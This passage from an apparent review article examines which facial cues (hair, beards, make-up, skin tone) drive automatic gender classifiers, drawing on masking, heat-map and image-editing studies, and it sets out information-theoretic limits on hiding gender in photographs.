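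The method may matter just as much, because Özbudak and colleagues first summarised each photograph with principal component analysis, which describes it as a mixture of patterns that each cover the whole picture. Blanking out the middle of the face therefore disturbs the whole description, so some of the nose's apparent importance may come from its position. They also found that gender was easier to distinguish in Asian faces than in faces of African origin, but this masking test can't show why.

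### The IBM study

The most thorough attempt to explain such differences in accuracy came from IBM, whose own product had done badly in the Gender Shades audit. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) assembled 1,204 portraits to approximate the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. IBM's Watson service correctly labelled 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. The researchers examined skin tone, then hair, then the face itself as possible causes.

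To change skin tone, they separated each pixel into one value for brightness and two for colour. Almost all the variation in skin tone between portraits was in brightness. Their simpler method shifted the most common brightness among the skin pixels by adding a constant to the whole image. A slower method, optimal transport, gave the skin the full range of brightness values from another person's portrait while changing the image as little as possible, and the results looked more realistic.

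Altering skin tone hardly changed Watson's scores, which run from 0 to 1. Lightening the darker-skinned women's skin changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of them with the simple method and for 76.6% with optimal transport. Darkening the lighter-skinned women's skin had even less effect. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect on the label.

That is a fair description of the average, but optimal transport did correct the labels of 9 of the 212 darker-skinned women, about a quarter of those Watson had misclassified. Those nine women amount to four percentage points, while the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women was 16 points, so skin tone could account for some of the errors but not most. The simple method also leaves the difference in brightness between the eyes, lips and skin largely unchanged, so its results are weak evidence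 about the contrast that Russell measured.

Hair looked more promising, because 29 of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. The researchers sorted all the women by hair length and compared Watson's accuracy:

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than the lighter-skinned women (46%), but this explains only a small part of the gap. If the two groups had worn short hair equally often, at the lighter-skinned women's rate, accuracy on the darker-skinned women would have risen by about 0.26 × 17, or four points. Among women with hair of the same length, accuracy was still 7.5 to 15 points lower for the darker-skinned women. The comparison also can't establish that hair caused the errors, since women with short hair may differ in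 age or make-up too. All the men in the collection had short hair, so the same comparison couldn't be made for them.

Muthukumar and colleagues doubted that they could change a hairstyle convincingly without changing anything else, so they removed the hair by cropping. Watson could not be restricted to these tight crops, and they trained new classifiers on photographs from CelebA instead. One used facial features computed by another IBM service, and the other used features from ResNet-50, a widely used neural network design. The last column below gives the ResNet-50 results for one of two settings:

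| Group | Watson, ordinary portrait | IBM features, no hair | ResNet-50 features, no hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 82.5% | 66.3% | 82.5% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 98.5% | 80.6% | 97.6% |
| Darker-skinned men | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 99.5% | 96.9% | 97.2% |

With no hair in view, the ResNet-50 version stayed above 95% accuracy for three of the four groups, with a gap of 15 points between the two groups of women. With the other setting, the gap was 20 points. These results support the claim that a classifier trained without hair can still infer gender and still makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women. They don't support the researchers' broader inference that hair is unimportant, because Watson itself did see hair and may well have relied on it. Covering one's hair to hide one's gender might work against a classifier trained on images that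 show hair, but probably not against one trained without it.

### Finding a region that is enough

The last part of the study asks how little of a face a classifier needs in order to reach the same answer. Muthukumar and colleagues used an existing technique, the contrastive explanations method, which searches for a sparse image, Δ, made of a few parts of the original. For a woman's portrait, the computer looks for the Δ that makes this total as small as possible:

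c × max(m − f, −10) + 0.1 × (sum of |Δ|) + (sum of Δ²)

Here f and m are the classifier's raw scores for "female" and "male" when given only Δ. The first term shrinks as f rises relative to m, until f exceeds m by 10, which corresponds to a probability above 99.99%. The other two terms penalize pixels that are not blank. The sum of |Δ| pushes unneeded pixels to zero, and the sum of Δ² discourages very large values. The constant c sets the weight given to a stronger "female" result relative to a sparser image.

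Suppose restoring the lips widens the female lead by 6. The first term then falls by 6c, so the search keeps the lips if their pixels add less than 6c to the other two terms. If restoring the forehead doesn't widen the lead, it only raises the total, so the search leaves the forehead blank.

For women whom the classifier labelled correctly, the surviving parts were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips often pink or red. For men they were the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that make-up is partly responsible, because the training photographs show celebrities, who wear more of it than most people. They also cite measurements showing that women of European and African descent differ on average in their lips and cheekbones. They suggest that a classifier trained mainly on European faces learns a pattern that fits African faces less well.

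This explanation is plausible but untested, since no experiment in the study changed anyone's lips or cheekbones. The search also needed access to the classifier's internals, which Watson did not allow, so the researchers ran it on a small network they had trained themselves. That network labelled only 70.5% of darker-skinned women and 86.8% of lighter-skinned women correctly, and it may have relied on different features than Watson did.

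A part can also be enough to infer gender without being the most informative. For men, the forehead was among the surviving parts, yet it came last in the Adience test. The search looks for a small combination of parts that produces a confident answer, and many other combinations might do nearly as well.

### How much face the hair leaves visible

Hair also affects how much of the face a photograph shows. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, used a neural network to label every pixel in aligned face crops as face or background, counting hair and neck as background. Their main source was MORPH, a large collection of mugshot-style photographs. The face filled about 25% to 45% of the crop in a larger share of women's images than men's, while a larger share of men's images fell between about 45% and 70%. Women's hair more often covered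 the ears and the sides of the face, and men's chins reached slightly lower.

Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, measured how much of each face crop was hair in the same collection. Hair most often filled 40% to 50% of the crop for white women. The share varied widely for African-American women, from about 10% to 50%, and was below 20% for most men of both groups. The software found facial hair on 70% of the images of white men, 90% of those of African-American men, and almost none of those of women. The 90% figure is too high, since the software correctly labelled only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men in a check.

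Both studies were about face matching, where these differences explain much of the lower accuracy on women. The differences also matter for gender inference because the amount of visible skin is a cue. A classifier could use it without examining any facial features, and a patch over the eyes, nose and mouth barely changes it. MORPH isn't typical, and may exaggerate how common beards are. In the researchers' own collection of white volunteers, only 25% of the men's images showed facial hair.

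### Newer networks

Quaresmini and Zanotti noted in 2025 that it was still unclear which facial features convey gender. The latest studies have not answered this for newer networks, mostly because they apply masks and heat maps to other tasks.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) trained a small classifier on CLIP's image features to label AI-generated faces as gay or straight, then measured how much each region of the face contributed. Skin and hair had the largest weights, and hair mattered more for female-presenting faces than for male-presenting ones. Since the faces were generated, the classifier was probably learning an image generator's stereotypes. A gender classifier built on CLIP might also rely heavily on hair, but this experiment can't confirm that.

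*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) made heat maps for a network that predicts whether annotators called a face attractive. On young faces that annotators perceived as female, the maps highlighted the area around the nose and mouth. On young male-perceived faces they highlighted the forehead and mouth, and on older male-perceived faces mainly the upper forehead. The forehead results resemble IBM's finding about men's foreheads, but this network predicts a different label, and each map averages only the 64 highest-scoring images in its group.

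Masking can also affect men's and women's photographs unequally. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) measured how much a face matcher's similarity score drops when small, carefully chosen areas of the image are covered. With one older network, VGG-16, covering just 1% of the image lowered the score by 0.116 for women and 0.080 for men. The drop was also larger for women with most of the other networks. In wider photographs, the body carries gender information too. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) shows that a linear classifier can predict gender from the features that networks compute from images of people's bodies.

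### Problems with masks and heat maps

Ordinary training photographs rarely show a face with a black rectangle on it, so if a classifier's accuracy falls when a rectangle covers the mouth, the cause may be the missing mouth or the unfamiliar rectangle. The rectangle can also act as a cue, since a dark shape over the chin might resemble a beard and make the classifier more likely to answer "male". Blurring the region or filling it with skin colour avoids a hard edge but introduces other unusual patterns.

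Researchers can avoid this by training a new classifier on the masked or cropped images, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did for each region and the IBM team did for faces without hair. But this shows what information remains in the images, whereas masking the input of an existing classifier shows what that classifier depends on.

Heat maps leave the photograph intact, but they don't prove which features cause the prediction either. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* used Grad-CAM, which highlights areas where the network's internal signals are strong and where strengthening them is estimated to raise the score. *Physiognomy Revisited* used Integrated Gradients, which starts from a reference image, often a blank one, gradually turns it into the photograph, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. Large regions such as skin can have a high total simply because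 they contain many pixels. Neither method tests how the score would change if the person had a different mouth or haircut.

Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the face affect the network's output. If the map highlights the mouth, the network may be responding to lipstick, the shape of the lips, a moustache or a smile. A patch over the mouth can't separate these because it hides all four.

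## Editing experiments: changing hair, beard, make-up or face shape

Unlike a patch, an edit can change one cue without changing the features around it. If removing lipstick from an image changes a classifier's score, the lipstick affected the score, provided the edit changed nothing else. Researchers have made such edits with image generators and, in one study, collected photographs of people who changed their own faces with cosmetics.

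### How one edit can flip the label

The total z, which a classifier converts into a score, is the *log-odds* of "male": the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "male" to the probability of "female". Cues that suggest "male" raise z, and cues that suggest "female" lower it. For example, suppose a classifier gives a bearded man's photograph a total of +2, which converts to a score of 88% "male". If the beard contributes 3 units, shaving it off lowers the total to −1, or 27%, and the label changes to "female" even though his jaw, brows and nose are the same.

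Shaving changes this man's label because his score was close to the threshold. Another man, with short hair, a heavy brow and a wide jaw, might start at +6. Without his beard he would be at +3, which is still 95% "male". A painted beard would move a woman with long hair and lipstick from −5 to −2, or 12% "male". The beard shifts the score by 3 units on all three faces, but a test that recorded only the labels would detect an effect only on the first. In a real network the size of the shift also varies from face to face, because later layers do more than add cues together. Someone hiding gender on a face with many strong cues would have to change several of them together, and one protection method, PriDSS, mixes whole facial regions.

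### What celebrity photographs teach a classifier

A cue gets a large weight when it is common in one group of training photographs and rare in the other. Suppose half the photographs show women, and 80% of the women but only 1% of the men wear lipstick. A face with lipstick is then 80 times as likely to be from the female group as from the male group. In a classifier that uses no other cue, lipstick adds ln 80, or about 4.4, to the log-odds of "female", and bare lips subtract ln(0.99/0.20), or about 1.6. Removing the lipstick therefore lowers the log-odds by about 6. If only 20% of the women wore lipstick, the same edit would lower them by about 3.2.

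Many of the women in CelebA appear to wear make-up, and most of the blond people are women. A classifier trained on it can learn to treat blond hair as a sign that a face is female, even though hair colour has little to do with gender in most groups of people.

In *Plausible Counterfactuals*, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020) used an image editor with thirteen adjustable attributes, including hair colour, fringe, eyebrows, moustache, beard, glasses and age. A search program looked for small edits that kept the photograph realistic but changed the label given by a CelebA-trained gender classifier. The program repeatedly made men's hair blond and women's hair darker.

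They then removed every blonde woman from the training photographs and retrained the classifier. The "male" score of a man's photograph now fell sharply even in versions where his hair was not blond. A woman's photograph switched to "male" largely because of other changes, such as a lower fringe and greater age, though hair colour still seemed to affect her result somewhat. They illustrated only a few faces and did not count how often each edit worked. Gender was also one of the thirteen attributes, so the blond men may have looked more feminine in other ways too.

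### Two photographs edited by hand

Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, let a person edit a face and watch the score change. Their tool finds the numbers from which an image generator can reproduce a given photograph. The generator builds the image in layers, and the user can replace the numbers for some layers with those of another face, such as one with shorter hair. A user who notices that the nose has also changed can discard the result and try again.

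The experiment used two photographs and the gender classifier from FairFace. In the first photograph, adding make-up barely changed the score. Shortening the hair produced a moderately confident "male" label, with or without added make-up, so hair length outweighed make-up. Removing most of the facial hair changed the label to "female". In the second photograph, longer hair moved the score towards "female". Make-up combined with brighter lighting unexpectedly moved it towards "male", which may be due to the lighting.

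Heat maps of the same two photographs were mostly inconclusive, with some emphasis on the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. Kirchler and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies mainly on hairstyle and facial hair. Two photographs can show that a beard sometimes decides the label, but they are too few to estimate how often.

### Transects: thousands of matched faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) made the same kind of edit on a much larger scale in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They call their grids of matched synthetic faces *transects*.

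The researchers generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They had people rate each face for gender, skin tone, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake it looked. For each trait, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the ratings from the generator's numbers. The formula's weights also give a direction for editing. For example, changing the numbers in proportion to the weights for hair length makes the hair longer.

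At first these directions overlapped, and shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. The researchers corrected this by subtracting the overlap. Suppose a generator is controlled by only two numbers, with weights of (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for hair length. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the two numbers raises the predicted hair length by 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, but it also raises the gender rating by 0.6. Subtracting the overlap, 0.6 × (1, 0), leaves the direction (0, 0.8). Adding this instead raises hair length by 0.64 and doesn't change the gender rating, so the editor has to multiply it by about 1.6 to get the same hair length as before.

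Balakrishnan and colleagues used the corrected directions to move each of 1,000 random faces to a neutral point for skin tone, hair length and gender. From there they made eight versions of each face, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.

People then rated all 8,000 images. If the settings were for a woman but people saw a man, the researchers counted the image as a man. Online workers supplied the whole project's 520,000 ratings in about ten hours, at 1.2 cents each. The researchers discarded images that looked fake or ambiguous and images of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

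They ran these through two classifiers with the same ResNet-50 design, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace. To estimate the effect of each trait on mistakes, they fitted this formula:

log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the face has a certain trait, such as a beard or short hair, and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is the change in the log-odds of an error when that trait is present and the other sixteen stay the same. If the error rate is 10%, for example, a β of 1 raises it to 23%.

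Balakrishnan and colleagues present the values of β as a bar chart, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and don't print the figures. The chart does sort the traits by the size of their effect:

| Trait, largest effect first | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Facial hair | Largest of all |
| Gender | More errors on women |
| Hair length | More errors on women with short hair, almost no difference for men |
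| Make-up | Significant, but smaller than for hair length |
| Age | Fewest errors on young and middle-aged adults |
| Skin tone | Negligible |

The gap between men and women was fairly steady among adults up to middle age but changed among older people and children. The CelebA classifier often labelled young boys and babies female, much as one product in NIST's audit did.

These are effects on the classifier's errors and are easy to confuse with effects on the label it assigns. If short hair pushes every score towards "male", it causes mistakes on women and prevents them on men. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men, the two effects could cancel out, and hair length would appear not to matter even if the classifier relied on it heavily. A small β is therefore weak evidence that a cue is unimportant for inferring gender.

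### Why transects and audits disagree

In the Gender Shades audit, the services made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on anyone else, but in the transects skin tone made almost no difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues also ran their two classifiers on a copy of the parliamentary portraits, and both did much worse on darker-skinned women, so the choice of classifiers can't explain the difference between the two studies.

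They attribute this to the parliamentary portraits, in which almost none of the lighter-skinned women have short hair and very few of the men have long hair. If a classifier tends to label short-haired women male, most of its mistakes on these portraits will be on darker-skinned women, and an audit that groups results by skin tone will show a difference. In the transects, short hair is about equally common at both skin tones.

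An engineer who had only the audit might add more photographs of darker-skinned women to the training set, but the transects suggest adding photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more photographs of children.

Hair probably explains only part of the audit result, because Muthukumar and colleagues found a gap even between women with hair of the same length. Both teams agree that skin tone matters little, but Muthukumar's team suspected that facial structure does matter, and the transects did not vary it separately. StyleGAN2 also tends to generate white-looking faces, so its darker-skinned faces may differ less in structure from its lighter ones than African politicians' faces do from Nordic politicians'. In that case, the transects would not reveal a cause that is present in the portraits.

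### When an edit changes more than one trait

The main objection to all these experiments is that generators rarely change only one feature. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, the generator often added a beard, perhaps because long-haired men in its training photographs tended to have one. Kirchler and colleagues found that an automatic "make-up" edit also altered the shape of the face and the facial hair.

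Balakrishnan and colleagues reply that the generator doesn't have to be perfect, because people rate every finished image. They record any beard that appears, so the formula can separate its effect from that of the hair. Suppose that longer hair makes errors on men 10 percentage points more common, that a beard makes them 15 points less common, and that 60% of the men who get longer hair also get a beard. A simple comparison of short-haired and long-haired men then finds an increase of only 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 point. Comparing men with the same amount of beard recovers the full 10-point effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues think added beards probably explain why hair length seemed not to matter for men.

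The formula can adjust only for traits that people rated, and nobody had rated earrings. After collecting the ratings, the researchers noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The earrings may have helped the classifiers label these women correctly, which would hide some of the disadvantage that the audits found. This makes the result for skin tone less certain.

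The formula also assumes that each trait has a separate effect that adds to the others, which Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge is not true. It uses only two levels of facial hair, so it may not record a beard that grows slightly thicker along with the hair.

The ratings are also a problem, because people use hair to judge gender too. If a haircut makes a synthetic woman look male to the raters, the face is labelled male, and a classifier that answers "male" counts as correct. If the raters are unsure, the face is dropped from the test. The transects can therefore detect where software relies on hair more than people do, but they will miss some of the reliance that software and people share.

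### Choosing edits that people accept

An alternative is to have people throw out the bad edits. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* for CelebA-CF, which pairs CelebA photographs with versions in which the person appears to be of the other sex. They produced 720 pairs by giving the image editor InstructPix2Pix instructions such as "turn the woman into a man".

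Five people then judged whether each edit was correct. Their guidelines listed ten features to check:

- facial hair and hairline
- jawline, chin shape, brow ridge and cheekbones
- lip fullness and skin texture
- Adam's apple
- make-up

Jung and colleagues included make-up on their list of features, although they did not regard it as a sex characteristic. The editor tended to remove make-up when making a woman look like a man, and they did not want to lose otherwise good pairs for that reason. An edit didn't have to change all ten features, but the changes had to be convincing and the rest of the face had to stay the same. They left hair length off the list because it correlates with sex in these photographs but isn't a result of it.

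Only 230 of the 720 pairs got at least three of the five votes. The judges rejected 80% of the edits that started from a man and 57% of those that started from a woman. With photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, 144 of 632 pairs passed. Five other people checked the surviving CelebA pairs and found that the apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of them, and that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in about 96%.

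The editor usually failed to make a convincing change, but removing a beard was enough to change the FairFace classifier's gender prediction on one photograph. These results are only loosely comparable, because the judges checked a list of ten features with the original photograph beside the edited one. A stranger who sees only the edited face may check far fewer features.

Jung and colleagues used the CelebA pairs to test classifiers that predict blond hair rather than gender. An ordinary classifier changed its prediction for 10.3% of the faces when the apparent sex changed. In a separate set of 160 photographs, it changed its prediction for 15.3% when the researchers altered the length of the hair. They then trained a classifier to respond the same way to both versions of each face. Changing the sex now affected only 2.5% of predictions, but changing the hair length, a cue that usually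 accompanies sex, affected 20.4%. A gender classifier trained to ignore beards might likewise rely more on hair.

### Make-up on real faces

Make-up avoids the problems of image generators because it is applied to the person's actual skin. Chen, Dantcheva and Ross (2014), in *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms*, collected images from YouTube tutorials in which 30 men made themselves up to look like women and 32 women made themselves up to look like men. They used two images of each person before the make-up and two after, and cropped them to the face so that wigs and clothes had little influence.

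The men hid stubble and blemishes with foundation, then put on eye make-up and lipstick. The women used foundation to reduce the contrast around their eyes and lips, shaded the sides of the nose, thickened their eyebrows, and painted on moustaches and beards. The changes in contrast match the sex difference that Russell measured.

Chen and colleagues tested a commercial product, the open-source program OpenBR, and a classifier based on AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple comparisons between pairs of pixels. "Labels flipped" below is the share of images with a correct label before the make-up whose counterparts got the opposite label afterwards:

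| Classifier | Men labelled male, before → after | Labels flipped | Women labelled female, before → after | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 68.3% → 6.7% | 95.1% | 100% → 39.1% | 60.9% |
| AdaBoost | 78.3% → 30.0% | 70.2% | 53.1% → 9.4% | 88.2% |
| OpenBR | 55.0% → 15.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% → 46.9% | 47.8% |

The effect is large for every classifier, whether men use make-up to look female or women use it to look male. Chen and colleagues note that looking female seemed slightly easier, and suggest that make-up can conceal male features more easily than it can create them.

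A simpler explanation may be that each classifier already leaned towards one label on these images before the make-up was applied. Without make-up, the commercial product labelled almost a third of the men female and none of the women male. OpenBR also leaned towards "female", and both were easier to fool with men made up as women. AdaBoost leaned towards "male" and was easier to fool with women made up as men. When a classifier leans towards one label, many faces of the other gender start close to the threshold, so a smaller change in log-odds is enough to flip their label.

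Those figures also show that the classifiers performed poorly on video images. On a standard set of portraits, each had correctly labelled about 83% or more of both men and women, but here OpenBR correctly labelled only 55% of the men before they put on any make-up. People who post tutorials are also unusually skilled and have reason to show their most successful work, so everyday make-up would probably have a smaller effect. The three classifiers are also more than a decade old. The experiment does establish that cosmetics can change the label without any change to hair or bone structure.

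### Eyes, nose and mouth

The tutorials can't show which part of the make-up changed the inferred gender. A man who covers his stubble, darkens his eyelashes and paints his lips changes several parts of his face at once. A painted moustache changes only the area around the mouth, but the women who wore one had usually changed their eyebrows and nose as well.

There is little evidence on how software responds to separate edits of the eyes, nose or mouth. Balakrishnan and colleagues had no ratings for the shape of any of these features. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser could adjust the eyebrows and open or close the mouth, but they single out hair colour in their results. Brown and Perrett made the best controlled edits of individual features with their grafts, but they tested people, and a classifier trained on photos of celebrities could well weigh the features differently.

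Chen and colleagues used pictures of 51 women, each shown without make-up and with three combinations added digitally: lipstick alone, eye make-up alone, and both with foundation. They used these pictures only to test age estimates, which changed less with lipstick than with eye make-up. Running the same pictures through a gender classifier would show how far lipstick alone moves the score towards "female".

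## Theory: when an altered image still gives gender away

Even if many classifiers fail to infer gender from an altered image, someone may later build one that succeeds. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, sets limits that apply to every classifier, including future ones.

### The best possible adversary

A method hides gender from every possible adversary only if the altered images of male-labelled people and those of female-labelled people have the same distribution, which means that each kind of altered image is equally common in both groups. Faces can still differ from one another within each group.

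If the distributions differ, the *total variation distance* measures by how much. Pick any set of altered images, such as all those with dark pixels around the mouth, and compare the share of male-labelled images that fall in it with the share of female-labelled images that do. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any set can produce. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For groups of equal size, it determines the highest accuracy that any adversary can reach:

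best accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × (total variation distance)

The first 1/2 is the accuracy of a coin toss. The other term is the accuracy gained from the altered image, which ranges from 0 to 50 percentage points. A gain of 50 points means every guess is correct.

The formula follows from a result in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an adversary's advantage as the difference between how often it answers "male" for male-labelled faces and for female-labelled faces. The largest advantage and the smallest sum of the two error rates always add to 1. If the adversary can use any rule, its largest advantage is the total variation distance, d. The smallest sum of the error rates is then 1 − d, so their average is (1 − d)/2 and the accuracy is (1 + d)/2.

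Suppose that heavy blurring leaves only three kinds of image:

| What the blurred image shows | Male-labelled | Female-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 70% | 30% |
| Long hair | 10% | 50% |
| Hair not visible | 20% | 20% |

The largest gap is 40 points, so the best possible accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. An adversary reaches it by answering "male" for short hair, "female" for long hair, and either answer for the rest. A larger neural network can't do better on these images. A classifier that looks only for beards might score 50%, which would make the blurring seem to hide gender completely.

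If the groups differ in size, the formula still gives the best balanced accuracy. But it covers only what the adversary learns from the altered image, not other clues to gender, such as the name Maria posted with a selfie.

### What restoration can add

An adversary can sharpen a blurred photograph, remove noise from it, or have an image generator fill in a masked mouth. The *data-processing inequality* limits what this can achieve. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If both gender labels are equally common, the uncertainty about a person's label is 1 bit. For a gender label A, an altered image Z and any processing t:

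I(t(Z); A) ≤ I(Z; A)

The processed image cannot contain more information about gender than the altered image did. *Optimal Utility-Privacy Trade-off with Total Variation Distance as a Privacy Measure* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2018) proves the same for a measure based on total variation distance, so processing can't raise the best possible accuracy either. If a generator fills in a masked mouth with a moustache, it computes the moustache from the visible part of the face and from what it learned on other people's photographs, so an ideal classifier could have drawn the same conclusion without the moustache.

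Real classifiers are not ideal, so restoring an altered image can help them a great deal. For example, a photographic negative contains the same information as the original, because anyone can invert it. A fixed classifier may still fail on the negative, and inverting the image fixes this.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines *usable information* as the amount by which data improves the predictions of a particular family of models. Processing the data can increase it. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does but is almost useless to a reader until someone decrypts it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar case for observers with limited computing time. Restoration attacks on altered faces rely on the same effect. According to Computer Vision News (2024), the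 biometrics researcher Peter Rot has recovered concealed gender this way.

Encryption also shows that a method can be useful without defeating every conceivable adversary. A well-encrypted photograph contains its subject's gender in theory, but nobody can extract it without the key. Encryption can't hide gender in a selfie that friends and ordinary face matchers are supposed to use, because they would all need the key.

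### Five cues

Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote over five cues, such as the hair, brows, jaw, skin and lips. Each cue points to the correct label 80% of the time, and whether one is right has no bearing on the others. The vote is correct if at least three cues are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

So the classifier is 94.2% accurate. Suppose a protection method randomizes the lip cue by adding or removing lipstick with equal probability. At least three of the other four cues are right 81.9% of the time. Exactly two are right 15.4% of the time, and the lip cue breaks the tie correctly in half of those cases, so accuracy drops only to 89.6%.

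Making more cues random hurts the fixed vote more than it hurts an adaptive adversary, who knows which cues are random and ignores them:

| Random cues | Fixed vote | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When four of the five cues are random, the fixed vote is not much better than guessing, but the adaptive adversary is still right 80% of the time.

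A designer who tests only against the fixed vote may prefer to set the lips to the opposite gender every time, with lipstick on every man and none on any woman. The vote is then correct only if at least three of the other four cues are right, so its accuracy falls to 81.9%, compared with 89.6% for random lips. But an adaptive adversary can infer the opposite gender from the lips, ignore the other cues, and be right 100% of the time. Error rates above 50%, such as those reported for the perturbation method PrivacyNet, are a warning sign of the same weakness.

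The 100% result is higher than the 94.2% the original photograph allowed, but it doesn't break the data-processing inequality, because the method used information from outside the photograph. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) says the inequality holds "in the absence of additional information sources". Here the additional source was each person's gender label, which the method needed in order to choose the opposite gender every time, and which it then wrote into the image.

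If the method had only the photograph, it would have to guess the gender from the five cues and set the lips to the opposite of its guess. The fixed vote would then be 85.0% accurate. An adversary who assumed the opposite of what the lips indicate would recover the method's guess and be right 94.2% of the time, the same as with the original photograph. An app that asks users to enter their gender before it disguises their photographs could therefore reveal more than the unprotected photographs would.

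### Local and global traits

Real cues are correlated. For instance, people with long hair are more likely to wear make-up. If all five cues always agreed, together they would be right only 80% of the time, but an adaptive adversary who could still read one of them would still be right 80% of the time after the other four became random. Correlation thus lowers the adversary's initial accuracy and makes it harder to reduce further. It can also expose the alteration, because some combinations, such as lipstick and a full beard, are rare in ordinary photographs and suggest that someone has changed one of the cues.

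Rot divides soft biometrics into local and global traits. Computer Vision News gives hair length, lipstick and beards as examples of local traits, which are encoded in neighboring pixels. Gender and ethnicity are global, because people and software infer them from many local cues across the face. An image editor can remove a beard by changing one region, but has to change many regions to hide gender.

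But those regions also show who the person is. Rot warns that changing all the gender cues can produce "an image which doesn't have any identity-related information at all". Traits also overlap. A beard suggests both gender and age, and Rot points out that it is hard to alter the evidence for one without affecting the other.

### The conflict between matching and hiding

If a face matcher can still link an altered selfie to the person in it, an adversary who has another photo of that person with a gender label can match the two photos and copy the label. This works no matter how well the alteration defeats gender classifiers, because the adversary doesn't need one.

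Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) prove in *TEMPER* that this problem has no complete solution. If a template determines who someone is, and each person has one gender label, then the template determines the label, whereas perfect hiding requires it to reveal nothing about gender. The same applies to an altered image, since anyone can compute the template from it.

The proof assumes that matching singles out one person. A method could instead allow a few confusions, and researchers study this trade-off with the *privacy funnel*. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, look for the alteration that reveals the least about a private trait while keeping a chosen amount of information about the original data. With X for the original image and R for the amount to keep, the problem is:

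minimise I(A; Z), subject to I(X; Z) ≥ R

One proposed algorithm starts with a separate code for each possible input and merges codes two at a time. At each step it chooses the merge that removes the most information about the private trait while leaving at least R bits of information about the original.

In a club of four men and four women, each member has one photograph, and each photograph has its own code. Identifying one of eight equally likely people takes 3 bits, and 1 of these is their gender. Merging two of the codes removes a quarter of a bit about identity. It also removes a quarter of a bit about gender if the codes belong to a man and a woman, but none if they belong to two men. After four mergers of a man's code with a woman's, each code stands for one man and one woman, so it still contains 2 bits about identity but none about gender. An adversary with a labelled photograph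 of one member can find the right pair but can't tell which of the two the code came from.

No method can do better in this club. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that perfectly hiding a trait leaves at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the trait is known. Here that is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Each bit kept beyond those 2 reveals at least one bit about gender, so keeping 2.5 bits would leak at least half a bit.

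In theory, then, a system could hide gender perfectly while losing little of the information that identifies people. In a city with half a million men and half a million women, each man could share a code with one woman, so each person would be confused with only one other. In practice, nobody can pair up a whole population in advance, and the system has to give the same code to different photographs of someone it has never seen. It can base that code only on the face, and most features that distinguish faces also carry information about gender. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* cautions that some data may not allow any method to reach its bounds.

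If both labels are equally common, a leak of only 0.1 bits can let an adversary guess correctly 68% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. Makhdoumi and colleagues prove that an adversary's gain is at most proportional to the square root of the leak, so cutting the leak to a hundredth lowers this limit only tenfold.

Formal guarantees can also be weak. Zhao and colleagues prove that an adversary's error rate is at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)), where H is the uncertainty about gender that remains after the adversary sees the altered data. If gender is completely hidden and both labels are equally common, H is 1 bit and the lower bound is only 19%, although the adversary's actual error rate is 50%.

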